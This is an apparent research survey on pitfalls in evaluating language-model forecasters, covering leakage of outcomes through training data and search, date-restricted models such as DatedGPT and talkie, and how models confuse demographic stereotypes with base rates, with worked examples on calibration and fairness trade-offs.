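*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of leaks from published benchmarks and search engines. The most direct leak is training text written after the event. Asking a model trained in 2025 to forecast the 2024 US election as if it were still 2023 mostly tests its memory.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments, instructing them to use only knowledge from before a given date. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on questions that resolved before and after their real training cutoffs. Instead, a 52% gap in Brier score remained.

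To avoid testing a model on answers it may have memorized, researchers prefer questions that resolved after its training cutoff, but stated cutoffs are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They could not prove that its training data extended past October, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit that month and the model might have guessed the date. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, using only questions that resolved after the model's release.

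A developer's stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining text, and post-training can add later information. If the pretraining text ends in the autumn and raters the following spring prefer answers that name the winner of a winter election, the model can learn the result from their preferences. Paleka and colleagues expect such leaks to be small. The instructions a company places before every conversation can also contain later information. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although its stated cutoff was November 2024. A base model on its own has neither problem, so its cutoff is easier to establish.

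Search results can leak answers even when researchers restrict them by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result had a January date but mentioned the prize. Web pages can change while keeping their original dates, and their sidebars and comments can show later news.

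A search engine's ranking can also leak information about later events, even when every page it returns is old. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article about the Electoral College, presumably because the engine had learned to connect that date with the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A forecaster reading those results would learn that something important was going to happen.

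The choice of questions can reveal answers even to a model with no information about the events. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021. A researcher who includes it in a backtest in 2025 must already know the outcome, and since she would not have turned 100 until 2026, the answer has to be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset that Halawi and colleagues used had resolved early in this way. In the PROPHET benchmark, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason.

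Questions written from news reports have a similar flaw. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this before a body was found there. A forecaster who knows where such questions come from should therefore say yes, although the base rate of such an event is close to zero.

Other people's forecasts can leak into training data as well. Manifold users have been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model trained on their bets and comments can appear to forecast as well as the crowd by repeating its probability.

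Training a model on resolved outcomes, as Turtel and colleagues did, can reward it for hindsight. If the model learns who won an election and later practises on a question about that year's primaries, it can reason backwards from the result. Putting the training questions in date order prevents this, but, according to Paleka and colleagues, the model then practises only short-range forecasts.

### Accuracy falls as events get more recent

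A model that relies on memory should do worse on more recent events. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested this with Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions that language models write from each day's news. It covers January 2020 to December 2024, with 16,783 yes-or-no questions and 14,727 four-option questions, such as one about the starting price of Google's Pixel 8a phone. Eight models answered without access to news. They appear to be chat models, since some refused to predict the future. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers.

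| Accuracy on four-option questions | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |

Averaged over the eight models, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 51.7% on the four-option questions and from 64.7% to 50.7% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. Dai and colleagues describe these as declines of 11% and 22%, relative to the starting accuracy.

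If memory of outcomes were the only cause of the decline, accuracy would stay level until the cutoff and then drop. GPT-4 came closest to this pattern on the four-option questions, with accuracy falling by an average of 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after it. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost eight points between 2021 and 2023, entirely before its cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest that recent events are underrepresented in training text, which makes sense because people keep writing about an event for years. They also suggest that the models' understanding of the world goes out of date. When the researchers gave the models the article each question came from, accuracy was around 90%, but most models still did worse on questions about later events. So the decline overstates how much of the models' accuracy came from remembering outcomes.

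The accuracy that remains after the cutoff is also hard to interpret. GPT-4 scored 52% in 2024, twice what guessing would achieve. But Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the same benchmark's questions, and it answered up to 80% of later four-option questions correctly. It had no news and no knowledge of the events, so the wording of the questions and options must have revealed many answers. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing scores 50%, the same method achieved only 55% and 59%. Questions that people write before the event are therefore much less prone to this problem than questions that software writes afterwards.

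### The Polymarket test and its cutoff

Li and colleagues drew their 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets on subjects such as sport, politics, weather and cryptocurrency. Half were "pre-cutoff" questions, which had resolved by the end of 2024, and half were "post-cutoff" questions, which had resolved on or after 30 June 2025. All four Claude models, which are chat models, beat a constant base-rate forecast on the post-cutoff questions by 0.024 to 0.033.

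| | Stated cutoff | Brier score, earlier group | Brier score, later group | Lead over constant forecast, later group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.028 |

The researchers set the boundary using the earliest of the four models' cutoffs. Three of the models have cutoffs after 30 June 2025, so their training data may include some of the "post-cutoff" outcomes. To guarantee that it didn't, the researchers needed to use the latest cutoff.

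How much this matters depends on the model. Only 51 of about 1,500 later questions had resolved between the Opus 4.1 cutoff and the Opus 4.6 cutoff, but at least 480 of about 1,150 had resolved before the Sonnet 4.6 cutoff. Only 664 of the questions that both Sonnet models answered had clearly resolved after both cutoffs. The cutoff dates are also uncertain. Li and colleagues estimated two of them from release notes. They also list Sonnet 4.6 as released in December 2025, a month before its supposed cutoff, so at least one of those dates must be wrong.

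The mistake probably did not create the models' lead. Opus 4.1, the only model whose stated cutoff came before all the later questions, had the largest lead. Sonnet 4.6 had the most opportunity to remember outcomes but did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions. Scores on the 664 questions alone would settle this, but Li and colleagues do not report them.

They also found no sudden loss of accuracy at the cutoff. When they varied the gap between the cutoff and the start of the later group from 0 to 360 days, the score on the later group stayed between 0.180 and 0.195. This could mean that the models forecast well or that they remembered little. Scores on the earlier group suggest the latter. On that group, a constant forecast scored about 0.233. A model that remembered one outcome in six and gave the base rate for everything else would have scored 0.194, better than any of the four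 models did. Many Polymarket questions concern small matters, such as one day's weather, that few documents would report.

Results on heavily traded markets suggest that the models remember some outcomes. Sonnet 4.5's Brier score was 0.026 better on these markets than on lightly traded ones before the boundary, but 0.019 worse after it. All four Claude models shifted in this direction, as one would expect if they remembered some prominent events and found new ones harder to predict. The average correlation between the errors of pairs of Claude models also rose, from 0.53 before the boundary to 0.75 after it. Li and colleagues think this happens because the models fall back on similar cautious forecasts when none of them knows the answer.

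An easier check is to measure memory directly, which requires no new model. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes asking a model whether it recalls which way an outcome moved, then testing whether its forecasts are more accurate where its recall is stronger. If they are, memory is contributing to the score. This check can only detect the problem, because removing it requires a model that never saw the later text.

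### Models trained only on the past

*DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens of web text. The researchers sorted pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot contain news from 2016.

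They also made a post-trained version of each model without using modern example answers. A newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turned documents from the right year into questions and answers, but it could use only words from the source document and common connecting words. To check the cutoffs, they measured how well the base models predicted company news headlines from each quarter. For the 2020 model, headlines became steadily harder to predict after 2020.

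The forecasting test used about 61,000 daily sets of headlines about listed companies from 2014 to 2024. Each model classified the headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and the researchers compared its answers with the next day's return. For the leak-free forecast, they used a model with a cutoff one year earlier, so the 2015 model classified headlines from 2016. The 2024 model classified headlines from every year, including many that its training data could have covered. The researchers call the 2024 model's resulting advantage the lookahead premium.

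They ran the same test on two other dated model families: PIT, with 4 billion parameters, and ChronoGPT, from *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the change in the next day's return, in hundredths of a percentage point, for a one standard deviation change in the model's signal.

| | Leak-free model | 2024 model | Lookahead premium |
|---|---|---|---|
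| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| DatedGPT, post-trained | 28.3 | 33.0 | 26.4 |
| PIT, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 40.1 |
| PIT, post-trained | 5.9 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| ChronoGPT, base | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ChronoGPT, post-trained | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The premium of 26.4 for post-trained DatedGPT is highly significant. It is the coefficient on the difference between the 2024 model's answer and the leak-free model's answer, in a regression that predicts returns from that difference and the leak-free answer. This coefficient equals the weight that the 2024 model's answer gets when the leak-free answer is also available. It should not be read as the gap between the two models' own effects, which is only 4.7 (33.0 for the 2024 model against 28.3 for the leak-free model).

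That weight can be positive even if neither model has seen the future. When two models make different mistakes on the same headlines, combining their forecasts is more accurate than using either alone, so a regression gives weight to both. Replacing the 2024 model with a second leak-free model, such as one with a cutoff two years before the headline, would show how much of the premium comes from this effect. The simple difference of 4.7 is a better measure of what leakage added, although the 2024 model also scored slightly higher on language tests and may just read headlines better.

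These results are also the closest thing to a matched comparison of base and post-trained models on future outcomes, and they differ by model family. Among leak-free models, post-training helped DatedGPT enormously and hurt PIT just as much. The prompt was an instruction to classify the headline, which does not suit a base model, and the test measured the direction of the answers, not probabilities. The results are therefore little evidence of which kind of model forecasts better.

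Other studies have found smaller effects. He et al. built yearly versions of two models, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 and fewer than 150 million parameters each. ChronoGPT continues text like other base models, while ChronoBERT fills in missing words. They converted news into numerical representations and trained a separate statistical model to predict returns from them. A trading strategy based on ChronoBERT had a Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its volatility) of 4.80. A strategy based on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on text from most of the test period, had a ratio of 4.90, and the difference was not significant. They conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this task, though the separate statistical model may have made the result less sensitive to anything Llama remembered.

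Memory can contribute more when the model is asked directly. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), the same team post-trained ChronoGPT and had it label headlines as favourable or unfavourable. Trading on its labels gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two chat models with later cutoffs. This suggests that 54% of the better model's apparent skill remains without leakage, and that figure is a minimum because the chat models are also larger and learned from far more text.

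The team checked for leaks by having each yearly model complete sentences about major events. The models completed 76 of 80 sentences correctly when the event came before their cutoff, and none of 76 when it came after. For example, models with cutoffs up to 2007 ended a sentence about the global economy in 2008 with "market", and later ones wrote "crisis". The test recorded only each model's most likely words, so a model that gave a crisis some probability could still have written "market".

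Training a model on data from after the forecast date does not always improve its forecasts. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested yearly versions of models that forecast stock returns from past returns, using numbers rather than text. Versions trained on data from after the forecast date had larger errors than leak-free versions in 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market. Relationships learned from later years may fit earlier ones badly. A training cutoff after the test period therefore means that a score could be inflated, but measuring any inflation requires a comparison with a leak-free model.

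These language models are all small because each cutoff requires a separate model, or at least further training for each year. Larger models probably remember more. In the Polymarket test, heavily traded markets became relatively harder after the boundary for Qwen 32B but not for Qwen 7B. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen 7B was too weak to memorise even prominent events. The modest leakage in a 1.3-billion-parameter model may therefore understate the leakage in the large chat models that most forecasting studies use.

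### A model from 1930

The largest model of this kind, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), has a single, much earlier cutoff. It was trained on English books, newspapers, patents and other documents from before 1931. The base version, talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base*, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. In principle, it could be used to test forecasts of almost a century of events after its cutoff.

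The developers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the "On This Day" feature of *The New York Times* and measured how surprising the model found each one:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

Levine and colleagues calculate surprise from the probability that the model gives to the whole description of an event. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The researchers call this an early attempt and plan better tests of forecasting.

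A model's surprise at a description measures the probability of that exact wording, not of the event. A 60-byte description with a surprise of 1 bit per byte has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Even if the model gave the event a probability near 1, any one description of it would have a tiny probability, because there are so many ways to word a report. A model that rated a satellite launch as near-certain would still assign a low probability to the word "Sputnik". Rising surprise may therefore reflect new names and changes in writing style as much as a failure to anticipate events.

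The list also contains only events that happened, but checking calibration requires possible events that did not happen as well. One could write pairs of sentences, such as "Voters re-elected President Hoover in 1932" and "Voters rejected President Hoover in 1932", and compare their probabilities, as Sempere considered doing with GPT-3. One could then score the results against what happened.

Even this model's training data includes some text from after its cutoff. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the announcement shows a conversation in which talkie correctly names him as the president in 1936. The 13-billion-parameter model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in because old books can have modern introductions or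 footnotes, and library records can give the wrong date. The developers filtered their documents with software that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. It may have made events of the 1930s and 1940s less surprising to the model, which could partly explain why the sharpest rise came later.

The chat version was exposed to even more modern information, so the base version is the safer choice for testing foresight. The developers generated the chat version's first training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

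### When remembering is legitimate

When a user asks for a rate in a population, such as the share of American households that own their home, an accurately remembered Census Bureau figure is often what they want. But a remembered election result inflates a forecasting score, because the model will have no such memory of the next election. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) similarly argues that memorisation is not bad in itself, comparing a model to a student preparing for a game theory exam. Memorising the solutions to particular games is a problem only because it fails when the payoffs change.

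Models do remember published figures. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* describes an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a language model often reproduced economic statistics from before its training cutoff almost exactly. Neither hiding identifying details nor telling the model to ignore information after a historical date prevented this.

A remembered figure can be out of date. Suppose the share of a city's households without a car fell one point a year, from 30% in 2015 to 20% in 2025, and kept falling at that rate. A model whose training text ends in 2023 may remember the 2022 figure of 23% perfectly, but if someone asks in 2026, the right answer is 19%. Official statistics often appear a year or more after the period they describe, so even a new model's latest figure is somewhat old.

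*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) compared models' forecasts with market prices and tested whether the models could recall related facts from the recent past. Confident but false recall explained more of the disagreement with the market than missing recall did. Models that recognised they didn't know a figure did better than models that were sure of a false one. This matters especially for base models, because they nearly always produce a number when a prompt calls for one, whether or not they have learned the figure.

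Some tests separate remembering a figure from estimating it. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) mostly uses labour-market figures from after the training cutoff, so that models have to extrapolate. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) asks for economic indicators before their official release, when they can't be in any model's training data. The randomly chosen subgroups that Renda and colleagues used serve the same purpose. A good score on published national rates is weak evidence of how well a model would do on a population nobody has surveyed.

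A user can check whether a model is relying on memory by asking it for the same rate for several different years. A model that has learned a trend should give different figures for 2015, 2020 and 2025, and the user can compare the older ones with published tables. If the figure never changes, the model is probably repeating one remembered number. When a recent published figure exists, the user can put it in the prompt so the model doesn't have to remember the rate.

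## When does a demographic stereotype pass for a base rate?

A model that has no published figure to recall can still give a fluent answer about a group, based on what writers tend to associate with that group. The rate may be wrong, as when a model writes about engineers and makes most of them women. Better data can correct that error, but it can't prevent a second one, in which the model has the right rate but treats it as settling a question about one person. For example, about 20% of American software developers are women, so a model that guesses an unnamed developer is a man will usually be right, but a model that is certain of it is overconfident, because the probability is only about 80%.

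### A small base model against the labour statistics

*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared the jobs a base model assigned to men and women with US labour statistics. It tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The model completed "The woman works as a" and "The man works as a" 7,000 times each. Other prompts added an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, or used one of 200 first names instead, bringing the total to 396,000 completions. The researchers extracted the job titles with software and matched 44 of the 50 most frequent ones to official categories for 2019.

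GPT-2's split between men and women within each job was close to the real one, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.63 for women. It mostly erred towards an equal split. In jobs where women hold under a quarter of the posts, it overstated their share by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and in jobs where they hold over three quarters, it understated their share by 6.5 points. Exceptions included bus drivers and couriers, for whom it understated the share of women, and social workers, for whom it overstated it.

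The comparison shows how GPT-2 divides jobs between men and women, but not how well it estimates the share of workers who are women, because Kirk and colleagues rescaled its output to the real proportions in the workforce. Some lean towards equality is also unavoidable, since a model can understate a 3% share by only 3 points but overstate it by much more. Kirk and colleagues suggest reporting bias as a cause of the lean, because text may overrepresent exceptions such as male nurses and female plumbers. Ju and colleagues' counts on Reddit and Wikipedia gave that idea little support as a general rule. A small model's vagueness would also pull its estimates towards the middle.

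GPT-2 did much worse on the reverse question, which jobs women do. It described 11% of women as nurses, against about 4% in the United States, and 14% as waitresses. Its five most common jobs for women covered 41% of them, while the real top five cover 17%. For men, its top five covered 24%, and the real top five cover 10%. The next table shows how a model can be right about the share of women among nurses and badly wrong about the share of nurses among women. The table's figures for women are from the study, and its figures for men are invented.

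| | Nurses per 1,000 women | Nurses per 1,000 men | Women's share of nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Model | 110 | 14 | 89% |

The model overstates how common nursing is by almost the same factor for both sexes, so the errors cancel in the last column. Checking a model's rates in one direction is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy in the other.

Prompts that mentioned religion produced some of the strongest stereotypes. GPT-2 gave "monk" as the job of 4% of Buddhist men. For that to be accurate, the researchers calculate, each of the country's 1,000 Buddhist centres would need more than 70 monks, given a population of about 3.75 million Buddhists. They add that a writer who calls someone a Buddhist may mean more than that the person practises Buddhism, so the completion could be a fair guess about the text but a poor one about Buddhists. When prompts gave only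 a first name, leaving the model to infer the person's background, the answers were closer to those for "the man" and "the woman".

### The same worker ten thousand times

Chat models tend to exaggerate differences between occupations, as van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Generating the Modal Worker*. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write profiles of workers in 41 American occupations, and compared the profiles with 2023 labour statistics. Each model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which wrote 1,000.

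In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, while GPT-4 gave the same gender to 99% of profiles and Gemini to 89%. The models' share of women in each job follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the real share. The models make mostly male jobs almost entirely male and mostly female jobs almost entirely female, and the curve is steep in between.

A model would produce this pattern if it considered each worker separately and always chose the likelier gender. When 20% of developers are women, "man" is the best single guess for any one developer, but making that guess 10,000 times produces a workforce with no women. This could happen even if the model's estimate of the share of women were exactly right.

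The models sometimes made the minority gender the majority, which can't result from always choosing the likelier gender. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation (16%), most of the profiles had the gender that is the minority in that occupation. In 20 of those 27, the models made women the majority in a job that mostly men do.

| Occupation | Women in the labour statistics | Women in the profiles |
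|---|---|---|
| Chef | 23% | 59% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Software developer | 20% | 85% (Gemini) |
| Engineer | 15% | 78% (Gemini) |

The study's estimates of the average shift are harder to interpret. When its regression pools the four models, women come out 6.1 points below their real share in the median occupation, but when it treats the models separately, three of the four overstate women's share by 7 to 11 points. The counts for each occupation are safer evidence.

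The models understated the share of White workers by about 31 percentage points on average and that of Black workers by 9, and overstated the share of Hispanic workers by 17 and that of Asian workers by 12. Part of the White shortfall arises because the official figures can count a person as both Hispanic and White, while the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their profiles. If 60 of 100 workers are White but not Hispanic and another 20 are both, the official figures show 80% White, but a model that labels those 20 only as Hispanic shows 60%. This overlap can't explain why the models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers by roughly 48 points, or why Gemini described 99.9% of housekeepers as Hispanic.

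Models also assign political views in extreme proportions when they write profiles of people. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini wrote profiles from first names and described 499 of 500 people with male names, and all 500 with female names, as liberal. When the prompt stated a race, Llama 3.1 70B described at least 92% of people of each race as liberal. When the prompt instead said the person was a Baby Boomer, Llama described every person as conservative.

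### Why adding women did not correct the rates

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten chat models write the opening of a story about a character with a given job. They collected 75 stories from each model for each of 106 occupations and inferred the main character's gender from the name. In 35 occupations, at least 80% of the characters were women. Men reached that share in only five. On average, the share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in the labour statistics, depending on the model.

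The models still ranked occupations from most male to most female in a conventional order. The researchers compared this ranking with labour statistics and with a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings, with an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the ratings and 0.56 with the statistics. The models may therefore have learned what people think of a job better than who does it. But the ratings had an advantage because they covered each job title separately, while the official figures often combine several. For example, writers and authors have separate ratings but share one official figure.

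Chen, Zhan and colleagues suspect that post-training is the cause, because GPT-2 XL, a much older base model, made 82% of its main characters male. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) provides much better evidence, because it tests a single model, OLMo 3 7B, after each stage of its training. Each version wrote short life stories about people in 15 occupations, from prompts that gave a job and an education level but no gender. A separate language model labelled each character's gender. In a check on stories with a stated gender, 90.5% of its labels were correct.

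They report the results as odds, the probability of a female character divided by the probability of a male one. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so most of the change came at the first stage. The base model already overstated the share of women in nearly all of the 84 occupations they screened, so post-training mostly moved the shares further from the truth. The base model's stereotypes about which jobs are more female remained after every stage.

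The following invented example applies the final factor of 3.14 to three occupations.

| Share of women | In reality | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| Analysts | 40% | 25% | 51% |
| Carers | 75% | 80% | 93% |

For analysts, the base model's estimate of the share of women is 15 points too low, and post-training moves it to 11 points too high. For the other two jobs, post-training makes an existing error worse. Both models rank the three jobs in the same order, so a test of ranking alone would find no difference between them. Multiplying the base model's odds by a single factor could correct all three shares only if the model had understated the odds of a woman by the same factor in every job.

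The cause of the shift is unclear. Gadhia and colleagues searched the examples used for supervised fine-tuning and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones. Most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men, so the fine-tuned model had evidently not copied the proportions in its examples. The comparison also has weaknesses. The prompt changed along with the model, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction, and the researchers chose the occupations partly by the base model's associations with them.

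*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar result for expertise scores. Instruction tuning generally raised these scores but mostly left the demographic groups in the same order as in the base models.

None of these audits prompted a model to state a rate. Chat models can often describe a distribution that they fail to sample from, so a model that writes 78% of its engineers as women might still answer "about 15%" when asked for the figure. The error causes problems when a user treats generated people as a sample of real ones, for instance as respondents in a simulated survey or as test customers.

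### Census scores by race

When a model scores real people, researchers can check its accuracy separately for each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define calibration within groups as follows: for every group g and every score v,

P(has the property | score = v, group = g) = v

A model can be calibrated over a whole population and still give the wrong probability for each group within it. Suppose a model gives a score of 30% to 50 people from each of two groups, and 20 people in the first group and 10 in the second have the property being predicted. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, since 30 of the 100 people have the property, but the right score was 40% for the first group and 20% for the second.

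On the census income task, Cruz and colleagues found the largest racial gaps in the chat versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B. Among people with the same true chance of earning more than $50,000, Black people scored on average 0.17 lower than Asian people with Mixtral and 0.13 lower with Yi. A lender who approved everyone above a fixed score would set a higher bar for Black applicants than for Asian applicants. The other models had smaller gaps, and GPT-4o mini's gap narrowed when it wrote its estimate as a number.

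Base models tended to err the other way, scoring Black people too high relative to Asian and White people. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the scores, which are bunched in base models and extreme in chat models. An invented example shows how this can happen. It uses the scores of the base-like and chat-like models from the earlier example of 100 workers, but now there are two groups, P and Q, with different jobs.

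| | Low-paid jobs | Middling jobs | Well-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who earn over $50,000 | 10% | 40% | 85% |
| Base-like score | 38% | 46% | 58% |
| Chat-like score | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| Workers in group P (of 100) | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Workers in group Q (of 100) | 30 | 40 | 30 |

In reality, 26.5% of P and 44.5% of Q are high earners. The base-like model's scores are on average 16 points too high for P and 3 points too high for Q, so it favours P. The chat-like model's scores are on average 8 points too high for P and 18 points too high for Q, so it favours Q. Neither model is given any information about who belongs to which group. Bad calibration and an unequal distribution of jobs between the groups are enough to produce bias in either direction.

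This explanation fits the base models, whose calibration curves looked similar for every race. In the chat models, the curves differed by race, so the shape of the scores can't be the whole cause. Cruz and colleagues also measured how much each model relied on each fact by shuffling that fact among the people and recording the fall in AUC. By this measure, race mattered least of the ten facts. But AUC depends on how the model ranks everybody, so lowering the scores of a fairly small group changes it very little. Occupation and place of birth may also carry information about race.

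### From a group's rate to one person

Suppose now that the rates are right. An employer wants to know which applicants can do a certain job. In group A, 30% of applicants can do it, and in group B, 20%. The employer sets a test that 80% of capable applicants pass and 4% of the others pass. A pass is 20 times as likely from someone capable, and this figure of 20 is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio:

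- Group A: 0.30/0.70 × 20 = 8.6, which is a probability of 90%
- Group B: 0.20/0.80 × 20 = 5, which is a probability of 83%

The next table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger evidence.

| Likelihood ratio | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| 20 | 90% | 83% | 6 |
| 200 | 98.8% | 98.0% | 0.8 |

Strong evidence about a person makes their group almost irrelevant. When the evidence is weak, the gap between estimates for members of two groups with the same evidence can be slightly wider than the difference between the groups' base rates. A forecaster who rejects a member of the lower-rate group who passed a test, because "most of them can't do it", starts from a true base rate but ignores the test result.

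A subtler mistake is to count the same information twice. Suppose that in both groups, 50% of applicants with a diploma can do the job and 10% of those without one can. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have a diploma, which gives the rates of 30% and 20%. Once the employer knows that an applicant has a diploma, the chance is 50% in either group, and group membership adds no information. But an employer who starts from the group's rate and then updates on the diploma, using the average likelihood ratio of 3 for both groups, gets 56% for A and 43% for B. Every number in the calculation is a true statistic, but the result still penalises the applicant from B for a difference that the diploma already accounts for.

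A language model could easily mistake a stereotype for a base rate, because it learns how often people associate a group with an outcome without learning which other facts account for the association. One can test for this by changing only the group in a prompt that contains other evidence, then comparing the change in the model's answer with the real difference between groups among people who share that evidence. For income, census records would allow a comparison of people of different races who have the same occupation, schooling and hours. If the model's answer changes more than the real rate does, the group label is affecting the answer more than the data justify.

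### Who may use a group's rate?

Economists have studied this problem since the early 1970s. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) traces the main theories to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow. In taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes a group. In statistical discrimination, an employer with no such dislike can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so they use the group's average as evidence. The paper also covers discrimination based on inaccurate beliefs. An employer who relies on a model's stereotype would fall into this last category but would probably assume the decision was statistically justified.

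The case for using the rate is that it makes forecasts more accurate. If groups A and B are the same size and the employer ignores group membership, everyone who passes the test gets a score of 87%, which is too low for A and too high for B, so it is not calibrated within groups. Greater accuracy is clearly useful when nobody is choosing between individuals, as when a health service plans how many clinics a district needs. It can also help individuals. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites medical research in which models that ignored group differences were worse at correcting for racial disparities.

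In the hiring example, however, using the applicant's group improves accuracy very little. It lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0025 for an applicant who has taken no test, and by less than 0.001 for one who has passed. The accuracy argument for using the group is strongest when the employer knows almost nothing about the applicant, and in that case it is usually better to gather more information about them.

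One argument against using the group rate is that a capable member of B who passes the test gets a lower score than a capable member of A who also passes, because of what other people in B can't do. Also, if employers expect less of group B, its members have less reason to train, and the rate stays at 20%. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (2010) surveys economists' explanations of how group inequality arises and persists. The recorded rate may also measure the wrong thing. Figures for "reoffending", for example, usually count new arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. In the United States, federal law generally forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, with some exceptions, so an accurate rate would be no defence in most hiring decisions.

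Fairness itself has more than one meaning, and the definitions conflict whenever the rates differ. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were correct and that no tool could have satisfied both sides. The quantities obey the equation

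FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's rate of reoffending, PPV is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who get the label, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who don't. In the data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If the label is right 60% of the time for both groups and misses 35% of reoffenders in both, the equation gives a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white ones. The hiring test instead has the same error rates for both groups, so the PPV of a pass has to differ, at 90% for A and 83% for B.

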